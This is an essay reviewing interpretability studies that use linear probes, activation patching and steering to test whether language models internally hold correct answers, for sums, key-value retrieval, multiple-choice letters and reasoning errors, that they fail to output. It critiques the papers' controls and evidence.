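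Some of the probes in these studies recover the right answer, while others predict only whether something is wrong. Only the first kind can support the claim that the model had the right answer internally, because a model can detect an error without having the right answer. For example, 17 × 3 can't be 52, because the product of two odd numbers is odd, and one can see this without working out that the product is 51. The single network that Sun and colleagues trained to predict whether Gemma was right is of the second kind, so it can't support that claim.

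### A sum that forms too late for the check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four small models could judge the validity of worked solutions to short word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The invalid solutions had a wrong number in the equation, the final answer, or both. A model passed only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one.

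| Model | Error in the equation | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models predicted the correct sum every time, but they usually accepted 5 + 8 = 16 when the final answer was also 16.

The models seem to compare the two written numbers instead of checking the sum. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, one attention head in layer 12 linked the digits of the final answer to those of the equation's result when they matched. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such heads consistency heads. For prompts with the same error in both numbers, they replaced the attention patterns of six of these heads with patterns from prompts where only the equation was wrong. The model then detected many more of the errors. But they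 also multiplied the patterns by 3.1. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so the experiment may exaggerate the heads' usual influence.

To catch an error that appears in both places, the model must compute the sum itself. Linear probes were trained to predict the correct sum on prompts that contained only the wrong one. They were nearly perfect in the upper layers of all four models, so they must have been right in nearly all the cases where the model accepted a wrong solution. They mostly failed in the middle layers, where the comparison takes place.

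Attention in each layer can draw only on states from the layer below, so a sum that forms in layer 22 of Qwen's 28 layers cannot influence a comparison in layer 12. Phi-3 also fits this explanation, because it was the only model with substantial probe accuracy in the middle layers and the best at detecting the same error in both places. With only four models, this could be a coincidence.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then gave Qwen's early layers the result that its late layers compute. All the results lie between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1. After Qwen has read "5 + 8 = 1", its late layers predict the next digit, which should be 3 but is written as 6 in this example. The researchers added the layer-22 state at the 1 to the layer-1 state at the incorrect 6. The share of solution pairs that Qwen judged correctly rose from 12% to about 93%, and its accuracy when only the equation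 was wrong did not fall much.

Because the score counts pairs, the patch can't have worked just by making the model call everything invalid. It probably let the middle layers compare the written 6 with the model's own 3. A useful control would be to add a state from a different sum whose last digit is 6. If the predicted digit is what matters, the model should then accept 16. Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved considerably with similar patches, but Llama did not.

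The patch suggests that the model accepts 16 because the result, 13, forms too late, not because the layers after 22 damage it. The probe alone, which recovers 13 at layer 22, might have suggested a readout failure.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had described a similar delay in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied two-step factual prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. They found that models identify the performer in early layers and begin the next step only later, when the remaining layers may lack the necessary fact.

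To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model applied the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. That figure overstates what one fixed patch would achieve, because many pairs of layers were tried for each question and only one had to work. The results suggest that the model could use an intermediate result, such as the performer's name, if it was available at an early enough layer. They don't show that the states already contained the final answer.

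### Retrieving a value from the prompt

A model can also fail to repeat a value that its prompt contains. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues call this a procedural hallucination in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). In one task, the prompt set KEY1 to one word, such as apple, and KEY2 to another, such as banana, and asked for KEY1. Long stretches of filler separated these parts and repeated the wrong word 12 times. In a harder task, the prompt gave a single key three values in turn and asked for the first.

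They trained linear probes to predict the right word from the state at the answer position. They then measured accuracy on the cases where Qwen2.5 3B printed a wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates:

| Task | Filler tokens per stretch | Model accuracy | Probe at layer 18, errors | Probe at layer 35, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
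| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

A random guess among 50 words would be right 2% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because the two-key prompt assigns only two words. A probe that detected both words could guess between them and be right half the time. It could do better by choosing the word the model was not about to print. Only the 73.9% result is clearly better than guessing among the assigned words.

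The correct answer is also always the first value, so a probe could succeed by detecting that value even if the state did not link it to KEY1. Asking for KEY2's value after the same assignments would test this.

Karim and colleagues describe the gap between probe and output with a ratio of mutual information. If $V$ is the right word, $H$ the final state and $Y$ the candidate that the model scores highest, the ratio is

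$$\eta = \frac{I(V; Y)}{I(V; H)}$$

A low ratio would mean that the output reflects little of what the state contains. But the estimate of the numerator comes from the model's accuracy, which gives only a minimum, so it can't show that the numerator is small. For example, a model that always printed the candidate after the right one in an alphabetical list would never be correct, but the right word could always be worked out from its output.

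They also looked for the layers that cause the errors by patching the outputs of late blocks from runs with harmless filler into runs where the repeated word had caused an error. They conclude that late attention blocks restore the right word and late MLPs corrupt it. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B, inserting the last MLP's output from the harmless runs lowered the right word's score by 3.3 points relative to the wrong word's.

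If the output from the harmless runs did more damage, this MLP must have lowered the right word's score more in those runs than in the runs with errors. Its behaviour therefore can't explain why the model failed. It looks more like the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied, which lowered the top token's score even when the model was right.

On the two-key task with 1,024 filler tokens per stretch, repeating the true assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can find a nearby value. But each reminder supplies the right word again, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have used the copy it had already stored. Karim and colleagues describe controls with irrelevant or false reminders, but report results only for true ones.

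### Steering towards the value that a probe decodes

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) ran stronger tests on 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt randomly paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one noun. They trained logistic probes on one third of the trials, used another third to choose the layer, and measured accuracy on the rest.

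Fourteen models made enough errors for the analysis. On these models' errors, the probes returned the right action 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight actions. The median across models was 29%, and the highest result was 65%, for OPT-1.3B.

They also kept the pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probes' answers followed the question about half the time on average, so the probes can't be detecting only which actions appear or which came last. This test included questions the models answered correctly, so it is less direct evidence about the errors.

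When a linear probe follows the question closely in a pairing task, that is better evidence that the model has looked up the answer than a successful probe for a sum is that the model has added. If a state contained the eight pairs and the noun in question, but the model had not yet looked up the answer, a linear probe could not reliably do the lookup itself. It adds separate contributions from the noun and the pairs, so it can't use the noun to select one pair.

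The researchers then tested whether the decoded action could correct the output. Štefánik and colleagues had needed the right answer in order to steer towards it. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered towards whatever action the probe returned:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\hat{c}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{e}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\hat{c}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{e}\rVert}$$

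Here $\hat{c}$ is the action the probe decodes, $e$ is the action the model was about to print, and each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average state for its action. If the two actions are the same, nothing changes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the state. This experiment used six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. The researchers repeated it with a random vector of the same length, and with the correct action in place of the decoded one.

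| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Repaired, random direction | Repaired, correct action given | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
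| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

A random direction is a lenient control because it usually doesn't point towards any of the possible answers. Steering towards one of the other five actions at random would be stricter, and would repair at most about 20% of the errors because only one of the five is correct. Every model except DeepSeek-Coder exceeded that rate.

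The column for the correct action helps explain the weaker results. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, steering towards the correct action repaired 94% of the errors, so the low rate of 31% must be mainly due to the probe often decoding the wrong action. In DeepSeek-Coder, steering towards even the correct action repaired only 18%. Changing the state at that layer has little effect on the answer, so the low repair rate is only weak evidence about whether the model had stored the right action.

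These repairs are better evidence than a probe's accuracy or steering with a known answer. They show that the state often contained enough information to identify the right action and that later layers respond to a signal for it. But the probe extracts the action and the steering writes it back as a new, strong signal, so the repairs don't show that the model's own copy was in a form later layers could use.

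It is also unclear why the model didn't choose the right action. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the output was no less sensitive to the relevant direction when the model was wrong. They therefore reject the idea that later layers can't respond to the right action in these cases, but they have no other explanation.

With a fixed layer and strength, the method repaired at most 19% of the errors in four small models from other families, and only 13% to 38% when it was given the correct action. In a version of the task where a later instruction changed a noun's action, the probe's accuracy on errors fell nearly to chance. The contrast with Liu's null result on medical questions is still informative, because Liu added the same vector to every question, while this method chooses a direction for each trial.

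### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then print that option's letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studies these two steps in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B, using school science questions with four options.

Linear probes predicted the winning option from the model's internal states at the end of the prompt. They succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens that introduce the answer.

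Normally the first option is A and the second is B, so a probe could be detecting either a position or a letter. The researchers therefore shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. If the first option is correct and is now labelled C, a position probe should still return the first option, while a letter probe should return C. Without retraining, the probes after the last option mostly tracked the correct option's position in the middle layers. The probes near the answer tracked its new letter in late layers. This suggests that the models choose an option first and find its letter later.

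Patching shows that the early signal is not enough to determine the letter. The researchers took pairs of prompts with different correct letters and copied between them only the part of the state that the probe reads. This had a negligible effect on the answer when done after the last option, but a large effect when done at the opening bracket just before the letter.

The model may carry its early decision along directions that the probe doesn't use, or it may not use the state after the last option at all. Another experiment fits the second possibility. At the line break after each option, a single number indicates how correct that option appears. The researchers moved the correct answer to a different letter, which lowered the original letter's score. Copying these numbers from the original prompt then recovered 87% of the lost score in Llama and 45% in Qwen. The model may therefore use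 the separate options' numbers to find the letter.

A model might choose the right option but print the wrong letter, which would be a readout failure. Wong and colleagues did not analyse errors separately, so they don't show that this happens. Their shuffled prompts could be used to test whether, when the model answers wrongly, the probe after the last option returns the position of the correct option or that of the option whose letter the model printed. If it often returned the position of the correct option, the model probably chose correctly in those cases but failed to find the letter.

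### Detecting a wrong step

An early mistake in multi-step reasoning can carry through to the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) created arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then trained linear probes to detect whether the context contained such an error.

The probes had an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and still above 0.91 when tested on a kind of error left out of their training. Measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the spread of its token probabilities, did much worse, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

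These probes detect that a step is wrong, but not what the correct value is. One kind of error added 1 to the correct result. With whole numbers, a model could detect this by checking whether the result should be odd or even, as in the 17 × 3 example.

The same probes did not predict whether the injected error would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance). Goel and colleagues treat this as a gap between what a model encodes and what it does. But they had trained the probes only to separate contexts with errors from contexts without them, and every context in this test contained an error. A probe that gives all of these a high score can't rank them by outcome. Testing whether the states predict failure would require training a new probe on the outcomes.

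They also tried to remove the errors. When a probe flagged an error, they had the model redo the previous step and continued from the new result. This reduced the share of cases the probes flagged from 96% to 100% down to 32% to 39%, but accuracy did not improve. The researchers infer that the encoded error is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. However, the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without injected errors, and the injected errors lowered this by only a few points, so removing them could not have helped much.

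*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) uses more of the network to distinguish right from wrong answers. Its detector processes a question together with each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score. It combines the change in the state from each layer to the next, the direction of the state in six middle layers, and a coarse code for the state's location. The "region" in the title is an area in the space of possible states, not a part of the network where errors begin.

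When trained on one set of reasoning questions and tested on others, the detector picked the right answer 10 to 21 percentage points more often than a linear probe on one layer. When trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it averaged 75.2% on the other sets, compared with 64.1% for the probe. However, on three of four factual tests, choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability worked better than the detector.

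The researchers supplied all the candidate answers, so the detector had to recognise a right answer already in the input rather than recover one that the model formed but did not print. The experiments also don't involve reasoning that the model wrote itself, and the main results don't test whether changing the detected signals would change an answer.

A probe for correctness may instead detect how firmly a model has committed to an answer. Suppose a model commits firmly to half of its answers and gets 90% of those right, but only 30% of the others. A probe that detected only commitment could predict "right" for the firm answers and "wrong" for the rest, and be correct 80% of the time. Yet it would miss every error the model had firmly committed to. Steering along the probe's direction might make the model more decisive without making it more accurate.

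The choice of probe target can make this problem worse. Wong and colleagues describe the target of their probe for each option both as the correct option and as the option the model will select, but these differ when the model makes an error.

Comparing a probe with the model's confidence helps separate the two explanations. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned their probe for the right action into an error detector by checking whether it agreed with the model's output and weighting the result by the probe's confidence. The detector's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence in its answer. It was only 0.025 higher than that of the spread of the model's probabilities, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so the probe may add little to detecting errors from the output alone. But the probe also identifies a specific alternative answer, which a measure of uncertainty can't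 do.
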